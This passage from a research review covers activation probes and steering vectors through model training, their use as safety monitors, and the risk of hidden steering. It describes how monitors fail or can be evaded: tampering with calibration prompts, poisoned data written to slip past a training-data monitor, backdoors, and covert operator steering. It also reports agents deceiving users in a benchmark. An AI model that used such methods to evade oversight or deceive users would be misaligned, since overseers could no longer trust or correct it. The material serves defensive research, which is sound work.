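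The later OLMo 2 stages hardly affected the threshold. This fits Heidari and colleagues' finding that their direction for being tested barely moved after SFT. Shire and Kim also describe two concurrent studies of OLMo 3 7B. One found that most of the loss occurred at SFT, and the other found that rankings survived but thresholds drifted.

The gap between Duan's large AUROC losses and Shire and Kim's tiny ones probably comes from how they built their probes. Shire and Kim trained on 3,200 prompts, averaged activations over all tokens and chose the best layer. Duan used at most about 600 prompts, read only the last token and included six fixed layers, whether or not they suited the concept. A well-built probe may therefore need no refitting after an ordinary update, but it still needs a new threshold.

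Setting a new threshold takes little work. Shire and Kim scored 1,000 stored harmless prompts with the updated model and moved the threshold, which brought the false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target in the first nine cases they tested. Mapping with one common fitting method preserved AUROC but left the false-alarm rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases, so it did not replace setting a new threshold.

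However, the stored prompts need protection from tampering. With 1,000 prompts, a 1% threshold sits near the tenth-highest score. If an attacker adds ten harmful prompts with very high scores, the threshold rises to their level. After this attack, the reset detector caught fewer than 2% of harmful prompts.

All of these probes came from finished base or chat models. A probe from early pretraining would have to keep working through much larger changes in the model. In OLMo 3, the harm direction kept rotating throughout pretraining, and directions from before about step 100,000 could not reliably steer the finished model. Early probes can also be weaker to begin with, as the truth probes in Pythia-6.9B were. Knowing that a concept forms early can help a developer decide when to start refitting probes, but there is little evidence so far that the first probe is worth keeping.

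### Refusal directions after specialist fine-tuning

Companies often fine-tune a chat model for a specialist field, and this can weaken its refusals even if the training data is harmless. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether refusal directions from before such training still work afterwards. They used versions of Llama-2-7B-chat and Gemma-2-9B-it fine-tuned for medicine, finance or, in Llama's case, law. In each, they edited the weights so that a layer's output had a larger component along the original model's refusal direction.

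They compared several choices of direction and layer on the medical Llama model, using an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. Without the edit, the attack succeeded 31% of the time. Adding the old direction at the layer where refusal was now easiest to control cut this to 4%. At the original layer, the old direction only cut it to 20%, and a direction extracted from the fine-tuned model only cut it to 25%. The old direction therefore still worked after fine-tuning, but it worked better at a different layer. A refined version of the edit also lowered this attack's success rate in all five fine-tuned models, though only from 66% to 43% in the legal one.

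These results are less encouraging for a detector. The best layer moved from 14 to 12 or 13 in the Llama models and from 31 to 21 in the medical Gemma model, and the best token position moved in four of the five models. In the medical Llama model, harmful and harmless prompts were harder to tell apart after fine-tuning, whether Chhabra and colleagues used the old direction, the new one or a freshly computed difference in means. They did not test detection at a fixed threshold, but a frozen probe would have had a weaker signal. Evidently, a direction can remain useful for steering while becoming less useful for monitoring.

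### Warnings from the training data and the weights

A developer who wants to know what fine-tuning will do to a model can also look for signs before it starts. Runjin Chen and colleagues used persona vectors in this way. For each training example, with prompt x and answer y, they had the model write its own answer y′. They then compared the two answers along the trait vector v, scaled to length 1:

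shift = average of (h(x, y) − h(x, y′))·v

Here h is the average activation over the answer. If v is the vector for evil, a large positive shift means the training answers are more malicious than those the model would have written. Datasets with larger shifts changed the model's character more during fine-tuning, and the same calculation could flag individual examples. Chen and colleagues also measured how far the model's activations moved along the vector during fine-tuning, and this movement correlated strongly with the change in the model's behaviour.

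The first method avoids drift because the developer applies the vector to the same model it came from, but it can find only traits for which someone has extracted a vector. OLMo 3 already has usable vectors for some traits after 0.2% of pretraining, so a developer could perhaps screen most of the pretraining data the same way. Chen and colleagues tested the method only for fine-tuning.

Harmful fine-tuning can also be detected from the weights alone. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, fine-tuned copies of four chat models, including OLMo 3 7B Instruct. Some copies learned to comply with harmful requests, some to refuse them, and others only did harmless tasks. Each copy's update is the difference between its weights after and before fine-tuning:

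ΔW = W_after − W_before

Bao and colleagues averaged the updates from harmful training into a reference μ_C, and those from the other two kinds into a reference μ_N. They then approximated the update of an unknown model as a mixture of the two, with neither share below zero:

ΔW ≈ c μ_C + n μ_N

The harm score is c/(c + n), so it is 0.25 when c is 0.3 and n is 0.9. The score ranks models almost perfectly by the share of harmful examples, but it doesn't estimate that share. Across 190 fine-tuned copies of each model, the rank correlation was between 0.986 and 0.992.

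The score separated two copies trained on identical prompts, one with compliant answers and the other with refusals, with an AUROC of 0.988, so it does not simply reflect exposure to harmful prompts. It also correlated with how often attacks on the models succeeded, at 0.72 to 0.93.

The method needs a trusted copy of the starting model and about four to eight reference copies for each type of training. It also fails on types of harm for which it has no reference. When Bao and colleagues taught models to write toxic text only after a secret trigger word, the AUROC was 0.23, meaning the score usually ranked these models as safer than clean ones. Adding references for this attack raised the AUROC to 0.72. The method compares weights directly, so it would work equally well if the concept of harm had formed late.

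### Does a shallow detector act sooner?

A model runs the whole prompt through all its layers before it writes the first word of its answer. A probe on the last layer can therefore block a harmful request before the answer begins, as a probe on the first layer can. Using the first layer saves only part of one pass through the model. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) used only the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Its probe took less than a millisecond, while writing an answer typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds. The probe's F1 scores on two public datasets were 83% and 84%, similar to those of separate safety classifiers with about 7 billion weights.

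Harm also seems harder to detect in shallow layers. For each model, Shire and Kim chose the layer with the highest AUROC, which was always between about one third and two thirds of the way through the network. A shallow detector would help mainly if it had to trigger steering in the same forward pass, because it would have to run before the layer the developer wants to steer.

Timing matters more when the harm is in the answer. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) compared probes on layer 48 of 64 in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with monitors that read the text. The best probe for early warning, which used a rolling score, caught 91% of harmful answers. It raised its first alarm a median of 14% of the way through the answer and gave false alarms on 1.7% of safe answers. Qwen3Guard, a language model trained to moderate text as it appears, caught 95% and raised its first alarm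 after 3%, with false alarms on 5.8%. Guan and colleagues did not measure whether the alarms came before the harmful part.

So the text monitor gave earlier warnings without access to any activations. But the probe needed far less extra computation, because it reuses activations that the model has already computed. Qwen3Guard needed about 760,000 times as much.

### What a 1% false-alarm rate means

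Most conversations are harmless, so even a small false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than correct ones. The intended rate is also hard to maintain. When Guan and colleagues set their probes' thresholds to give 1% false alarms on one set of answers, the rates on new answers ranged from 2.5% to 6.8%, even though the model had not changed.

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied how to detect deception in agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. They gave nine recent models everyday jobs in simulated apps, such as returning a purchase, and added pressures like a conflicting company notice or a broken file. A language model then checked each agent's report to the user against the record of what the agent had done. It judged reports deceptive in none of Claude Opus 5's runs and in 25% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

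A probe for explicit false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on Gemini runs, but at a threshold set for 1% false alarms, it caught only 7 of 37 deceptive runs (18.9%). Both results are possible because a few high-scoring honest runs can make a strict threshold nearly useless while barely lowering AUROC. With 37 deceptive and 295 honest runs, there are 10,915 deceptive-honest pairs, and an AUROC of 0.979 means the honest run scored higher in about 229 of them. Six honest runs that scored above every deceptive run would account for 222 of those.

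Suppose the same probe monitors 10,000 conversations, of which 10 are deceptive. At the 1% threshold, it would catch about two of the ten. If it also flagged 1% of the 9,990 honest conversations, it would raise about 100 false alarms, so about one alarm in 54 would be real.

Even this is optimistic, because the 1% applies to each neutral turn of a conversation and the runs averaged 16 turns. The honest conversations would contain about 160,000 turns, 1,600 of which would trigger an alarm. These alarms would affect from 100 conversations, if every turn in those conversations triggered one, to 1,600, if each alarm occurred in a different conversation.

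| False alarms per turn | Deceptive conversations caught, out of 10 | Honest conversations flagged, out of 9,990 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 2 | 100 to 1,600 |
| 2% | about 6 | 200 to 3,200 |
| 5% | 10 | 500 to 8,000 |

The catch rates are rough because there were only 37 deceptive runs, and the 18.9% is compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 34%. Zhang and colleagues also ran the transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied the probe to that model's layer 27 activations instead of the agents' own. A probe on the agent itself might do better, since it could pick up information that is not in the transcript.

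One benefit of reading a second model is that it can stay fixed when the first one changes. Guan and colleagues trained a 14-billion-weight Qwen model to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on harmless instructions. The average success rate of two jailbreaks rose from 5.8% to 50.0%. They then passed the model's answers through the unchanged 32-billion-weight model and blocked any that the probe flagged. This cut the success rate to 4.2% and raised refusals of harmless prompts only from 10.8% to 12.4%. But the second model has to process every answer, which gives up the probe's main advantage.

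### Probes in production

Google and Anthropic both described probes for production use in January 2026. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short texts did poorly on long ones, so a change in the inputs can evidently break a probe even when the model stays the same. Fixing the problem took both new probe designs and more varied training data. The findings informed the misuse probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini.

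Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) combines a probe that reads all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 with a classifier fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe flags conversations for the classifier to check, and the system averages their scores. On jailbreak attempts, the errors of probes and separate classifiers overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers, so a probe and a classifier can each correct some of the other's mistakes. Kramár and colleagues likewise got the best accuracy for the compute used by pairing probes with a prompted language model.

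This design makes a loose threshold practical. In the best case at the 5% threshold, the AgentDecept probe would send 510 of the 10,000 conversations to the second classifier, including all ten deceptive ones. If the second classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the 500 honest ones, five false alarms would remain. In the worst case, the probe would send about 8,000 conversations and save little work.

Both companies built their probes for models that had finished training, and neither design depends on a concept having formed early. A developer who monitors a model during training faces a further problem, because training against a detector can teach the model to evade it. It is therefore safer to use probes to decide what people should investigate, and to keep at least some of them out of the training signal. If a probe must guide training, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing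 Monitorability* (2026) suggests updating or refitting it throughout. Under both regimes, a linear probe could still read harmful content, but the probes' directions turned by up to about 90 degrees during training.

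## Does early formation make hidden steering easier?

The direction that lets a developer monitor a concept can often also change the model's behaviour, so someone could use it to steer the model in secret. Hidden steering here means changing a model's behaviour through its activations, weights or training data in a way that prompts, outputs and ordinary tests don't reveal. For example, a financial assistant might recommend one bank's products slightly more often, without any instruction in its prompt.

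### Who could do it?

What someone can change depends on their access to the model, and so does the evidence they leave behind.

| Who | What they can change | Where the evidence would be |
|---|---|---|
| An operator who runs the model | activations during use | outputs that differ from those of a clean copy |
| A developer or supplier | the weights | weights that differ from those of a trusted version |
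| Someone who contributes training data | part of the training text | the data and the trained model's behaviour |

Early formation could let someone find a direction at an early checkpoint, before any safety training, and later use it to steer the finished model. Some evidence supports this concern. In OLMo 3, harm directions from about step 100,000 onwards could change refusals in the finished assistant, and some very early persona vectors had small effects on it.

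Someone who can add a vector to the finished model's activations doesn't need an early direction, because they can usually also record those activations and compute a fresh direction, which tends to work better. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model instead. An operator might still prefer steering because it leaves the weight files unchanged, so checking the files wouldn't reveal it, but this advantage doesn't depend on when the concept formed.

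An older direction helps when the later model no longer yields a good one, as happened with rudeness in OLMo 3 after SFT. However, the older direction that still worked came from the end of pretraining. Someone could perhaps also have found a good direction in the SFT model by having it read rude text written by others.

The best layer to steer can also change during training. Heidari and colleagues found that in the OLMo 3 base models, steering most affected talk of being tested at scattered layers. After SFT, steering worked at fewer layers, and these stayed the same through later stages. Someone who chose a layer before SFT might therefore have to search again.

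The reply is weaker when a supplier releases a base model and leaves post-training to its customers. This supplier can't fine-tune the finished model, so any change it makes has to survive training that someone else controls. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that models resist further training and tend to revert to behaviour they learned in pretraining. If so, earlier training could matter even to a customer who does all the post-training carefully.

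### The best layer for reading is often not the best for steering

A probe needs only a consistent difference between two groups, but steering works only if the rest of the network responds to the push. For a direction v, a small push of strength c changes an output score by about

change ≈ c (g·v)

where g lists how sensitive the output is to each number in the activation. Training a probe doesn't involve g at all. Suppose that the first of two numbers separates men's voices from women's perfectly, but the later layers respond only to the second. The probe's direction is (1, 0) and g is (0, 1), so g·v is zero. The probe is perfect and steering along it does nothing.

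Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, compared reading and steering in three 24-layer speech-recognition models. They trained probes for the speaker's sex, age group and accent at every layer. They then added directions that pushed recordings from groups with more transcription errors towards groups with fewer, to see whether this reduced the errors.

In the Whisper model, the probe for sex was most accurate at layer 9, but steering helped most at layer 23. Across all layers, the probe's accuracy was unrelated to the benefit of steering (rank correlation 0.004). But for age in HuBERT, the probe was most accurate at layer 13, steering helped most at layer 12, and the correlation was 0.64, so a probe can sometimes narrow the search for the best layer to steer.

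The effect of steering can also fade in later layers. In Wav2Vec2, Bourrel and colleagues added a "female" direction to the layer 4 activations for men's recordings. The next layer's probe then classified 99.87% of the recordings as female, up from 8%. At the last layer, 41% were classified as female with steering and 40% without it. The model's word error rate rose from 36.76% to 36.88%, which could be chance.

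These results don't show precisely which layer is best for steering. No group's error rate fell by as much as 0.7 percentage points, so small random differences could change which layer looks best. The experiment also steered along a property such as sex but measured the number of errors. Still, the results fit the earlier ones from language models, in which harm was readable at many layers but easiest to steer at only some.

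When a concept can be read at an earlier layer than the one where steering works, hidden steering is harder in one way and easier in another. Someone who finds the concept still has to search for a layer where steering has the intended effect. But a monitor at the best reading layer may miss the steering, because a layer receives input only from the layers before it. If an operator adds a vector at layer 23, a monitor at layer 9 can detect only its effects on the text the model goes on to write.

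### What a model trained on last can affect later refusals

The clearest evidence that pretraining can have a hidden effect on later behaviour concerns training data. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, took an OLMo 2 checkpoint with a billion weights and about 49 billion tokens of training behind it. They made six copies and trained each on another 500 million tokens from a different source:

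- educational web text
- web text selected by a different filter
- text about how people and AI models should behave
- safety text, with harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts
- mathematical web text
- synthetic educational text

All six copies then went through the same SFT, which included examples of refusals, and the same DPO, which favoured helpful answers. Lu and colleagues repeated these stages three times per copy with different random seeds. For each copy, they measured how much refusal of harmful requests DPO removed:

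erosion = refusal rate after SFT − refusal rate after DPO

After SFT, the web and safety copies were within about one percentage point of each other on refusal, general ability and following instructions. The safety copy refused slightly less often, at 88.2% against 89.5%. After DPO, it refused more often, because its refusal rate had fallen less. Lu and colleagues also gave two copies the same safety text and filtered web text in opposite orders. The table shows erosion in percentage points.

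| Harmful prompts | Web text | Safety text | Filtered web, then safety | Safety, then filtered web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 2.6 | 12.7 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 25.2 | 44.2 |
| XSTest (harmful prompts) | 51.9 | 35.7 | 34.8 | 50.7 |

Lu and colleagues compared all six copies using the F statistic, which measures variation between copies relative to variation between repeated runs of the same copy. If the copies did not differ, F would be around 1. It rose from 3.3 after SFT to 16.4 after DPO. With six copies and three runs each, chance alone would produce a value above about 3.1 only 5% of the time, so the copies probably already differed slightly after SFT. But it would have been hard to predict the effect of DPO from those differences. After DPO, the safety copy refused significantly more than every other copy except the one trained on synthetic educational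 text, which was also partly protected.

The effect also appeared when Lu and colleagues replaced DPO with reinforcement learning and trained the web and safety copies to find greatest common divisors. Both copies reached about 59% accuracy, but the web copy's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the safety copy's by 6.1. The comparison gave a similar result in Pythia-1B, though there the two copies' refusal rates differed more after SFT.

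The difference was also hard to find inside the models. DPO changed the weights of the web and safety copies by almost exactly the same amount, and measuring activations along the refusal direction did not clearly separate the two. A developer who checked only that direction could have missed the difference.

The order test goes against the idea that early influence is the most durable. Safety text helped when it came last, but its protection disappeared when another 500 million tokens of web text followed it. The effect also shrank as the final text became a smaller share of all pretraining. Average protection compared with the web copy was 9.1 points at a 1% share, 3.0 points at 0.1% and about 0.5 points at 0.01%. The 3.0-point figure is uncertain because it varied by 4.5 points between runs.

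For OLMo 3, 500 million tokens would be less than 0.01% of the 5.9 trillion used in pretraining, which is probably too few to matter. The 100 billion tokens of midtraining equal about 1.7% of the pretraining total. If the same pattern holds for larger models, the people who choose midtraining data could have this effect much more easily than someone who adds a few documents to the pretraining data.

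Lu and colleagues made refusals last longer but did not test text designed to make them erode faster, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could use this effect to cause harm. Their DPO data didn't target safety, and a developer who included refusals at that stage might remove much of the difference. The safety copy also refused more harmless requests, and a classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were.

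### Building safety checks into pretraining

A developer can also use pretraining data to protect a model from later changes. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, split pretraining text into passages of up to about 100 words and used a small classifier to label each one. They inserted the label after the passage, either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with the type of harm. After an "Unsafe" label, they also added an end-of-text marker so that the model would learn to stop there. Supervised fine-tuning used the same format, and the finished model labels its own answers as it writes them.

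Li and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. A model trained on these verdicts throughout recognised 91% of unsafe answers, compared with 80% for one trained on them only in post-training. The habit of checking also lasted longer under fine-tuning designed to remove safeguards if the model had learned it in both stages. They suggest that larger models might need the verdicts only in a later part of pretraining. They didn't test this, but it would fit Lu and colleagues' finding about order.

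Li and colleagues also tested whether removing harmful text would be enough. They built an artificial world of drugs and their effects, in which a model should explain a drug's side effects but refuse to name a drug that causes a particular harm. Even without training examples that named a drug for a given harm, the model could infer the drug from the side effects. When the researchers wrote the first words of its answer, it gave harmful answers to 31% of harmful requests. After fine-tuning on harmless data, it did so for 43%. With safety verdicts in the training data, these rates were 8% and 2%.

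This protection depends heavily on who controls the model afterwards. In their main experiments, Li and colleagues assumed that the provider mixes a few of its own examples into any fine-tuning data and makes the model begin each answer with a verdict. Without these two measures, harmful answers rose from 0% to 21% after harmless fine-tuning and from 7% to 80% after harmful fine-tuning. This supports the reply that someone with the weights can simply fine-tune the model, even when its developers built safety into pretraining.

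### Poisoned data that looks harmless

Someone who can only contribute training data has to get it past the developer's checks. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested one such check at Anthropic by instructing a Claude model to write data that would make a small research model misaligned without alerting a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses on its own training data. Claude succeeded, given enough attempts. The test deliberately favoured the attacker by letting Claude practise against the monitor, which is only one of several defences. The researchers never deployed the resulting models, and such examples can help developers improve their monitors.

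A check can also fail because it tests a dataset on its own. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned data with little effect on its own can create a backdoor once clean data is added. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears mainly when a prompt contains a certain trigger. They suggest that the contrast with the clean examples leads the model to associate the behaviour with the trigger. A developer who tests a suspicious dataset by training on it alone might therefore conclude that it is safe, even though it could cause harm as part of a larger collection.

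One of Clarke and colleagues' harmless demonstrations suggests how concepts from pretraining could help an attacker. They trained models on outdated names for birds, and the models began to answer general questions as if they were living in the nineteenth century. A list of bird names can't teach a model how people thought and wrote in that period, so the models must have learned this earlier. A small amount of data might similarly bring out a malicious character that a model already represents. The model needs to represent the character by the time it trains on that data, but it may not matter whether it first did so after 1% of pretraining or 90%. Neither poisoning study compared models in which the concept formed at different times.

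Other research also suggests that reading the data isn't enough. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, describes poisoned data whose effect survived complete paraphrasing. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) instead looks at an example's gradient, which shows how training on that example would change the model's weights. Examples about different subjects can push the weights in a similar direction, so this method can flag data that a content filter would miss. It might still have trouble with the kind of poisoning Clarke and colleagues describe, because an example's effect there depends on the rest of the dataset.

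### Comparing checkpoints and recording where they came from

Changed weights are much easier to investigate with a trusted earlier version of the model. The developer can subtract one set of weights from the other and look for known signs of harmful training, as Bao and colleagues did. If an operator steers only the activations, the weights will match, so an auditor has to compare behaviour instead. The auditor could run the same prompts on the model and a trusted copy, then compare their next-token probabilities. The auditor would need access to those probabilities, and the operator could switch the steering off during the audit.

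Lu and colleagues' copies would be harder to tell apart because their refusal rates after SFT are nearly the same. A developer choosing between two checkpoints could briefly run the next training stage on both and measure how much refusal each loses. Lu and colleagues recommend that developers report a model's test scores together with what it was last trained on.

For training data, such a record would need to cover the whole mixture and its order, since both can affect the result. Published models rarely come with this much information. For weights, a developer can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching hash shows that the file is the one the developer released, but not whether the developer's training data was clean.

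Behavioural audits can catch some deliberate changes to a model without an earlier version for comparison. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the audit Anthropic uses before it releases a model. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models the researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. However, the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal their sabotage, so the result is weak evidence about whether audits can catch hidden steering.

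### Can a model notice that someone is steering it?

If models could reliably detect changes to their own activations, they could warn users about an operator's steering. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) tested seven chat models by adding a vector for a concept, such as "London", to their activations about two thirds of the way through the network. Without special training, the models reported the change in at most 8% of trials. After fine-tuning on 500 concepts, the best model detected 95.5% of vectors for new concepts, named the concept in 71.2% of trials and raised no false alarms when no vector was added.

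The trained models were much worse at detecting other kinds of steering. Gemma 2 9B missed nearly all weak steering, as well as vectors computed by methods that gave them quite different directions from the training vectors. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained and tested it with steering applied a quarter of the way through the network, it claimed to detect steering on every prompt, whether or not there was any. Someone trying to hide their steering would probably make it weak or use an unusual direction.

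Detecting the steering did not help the models resist it. In a test by Fonseca Rivera and Africa, all five models became easier to steer after they were trained to detect steering. When steered towards wrong answers to factual questions, Gemma gave the intended wrong answer 14% of the time before this training and 40% afterwards. One reason is that strong steering often made the original models incoherent, while the trained ones gave a fluent wrong answer. Detection training also weakened refusals. Without any steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests, up from 1% before the training.

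Some models recover from steering without special training. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes how Llama-3.3-70B can return to the question partway through an answer after researchers steer it towards an irrelevant topic. Smaller models stayed off topic. Hidden steering would be harder to recover from, because an answer that subtly favours one bank is still on topic.

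It is also unclear what a model detects when it reports steering. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added a condition in which the prompt told the model to be obsessed with a concept but its activations were unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which could otherwise distinguish steered from normal trials, often reported this as a change to their activations. They couldn't distinguish the prompt manipulation from steering even when "the prompt was manipulated" was a possible answer, so they may have noticed only that something was unusual. These models weren't trained to detect steering, so the result doesn't necessarily apply to models that were. For example, the version of Gemma 2 9B that Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained ignored random vectors 94% of the time.

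A general sense that something is unusual could still be useful as an alarm if odd but harmless prompts don't trigger it too often. But the operator who steers a model usually also controls what reaches the user, and could remove the warning. The warning would therefore help mainly when an independent auditor runs the model, or when the operator is honest and someone else has tampered with the system.
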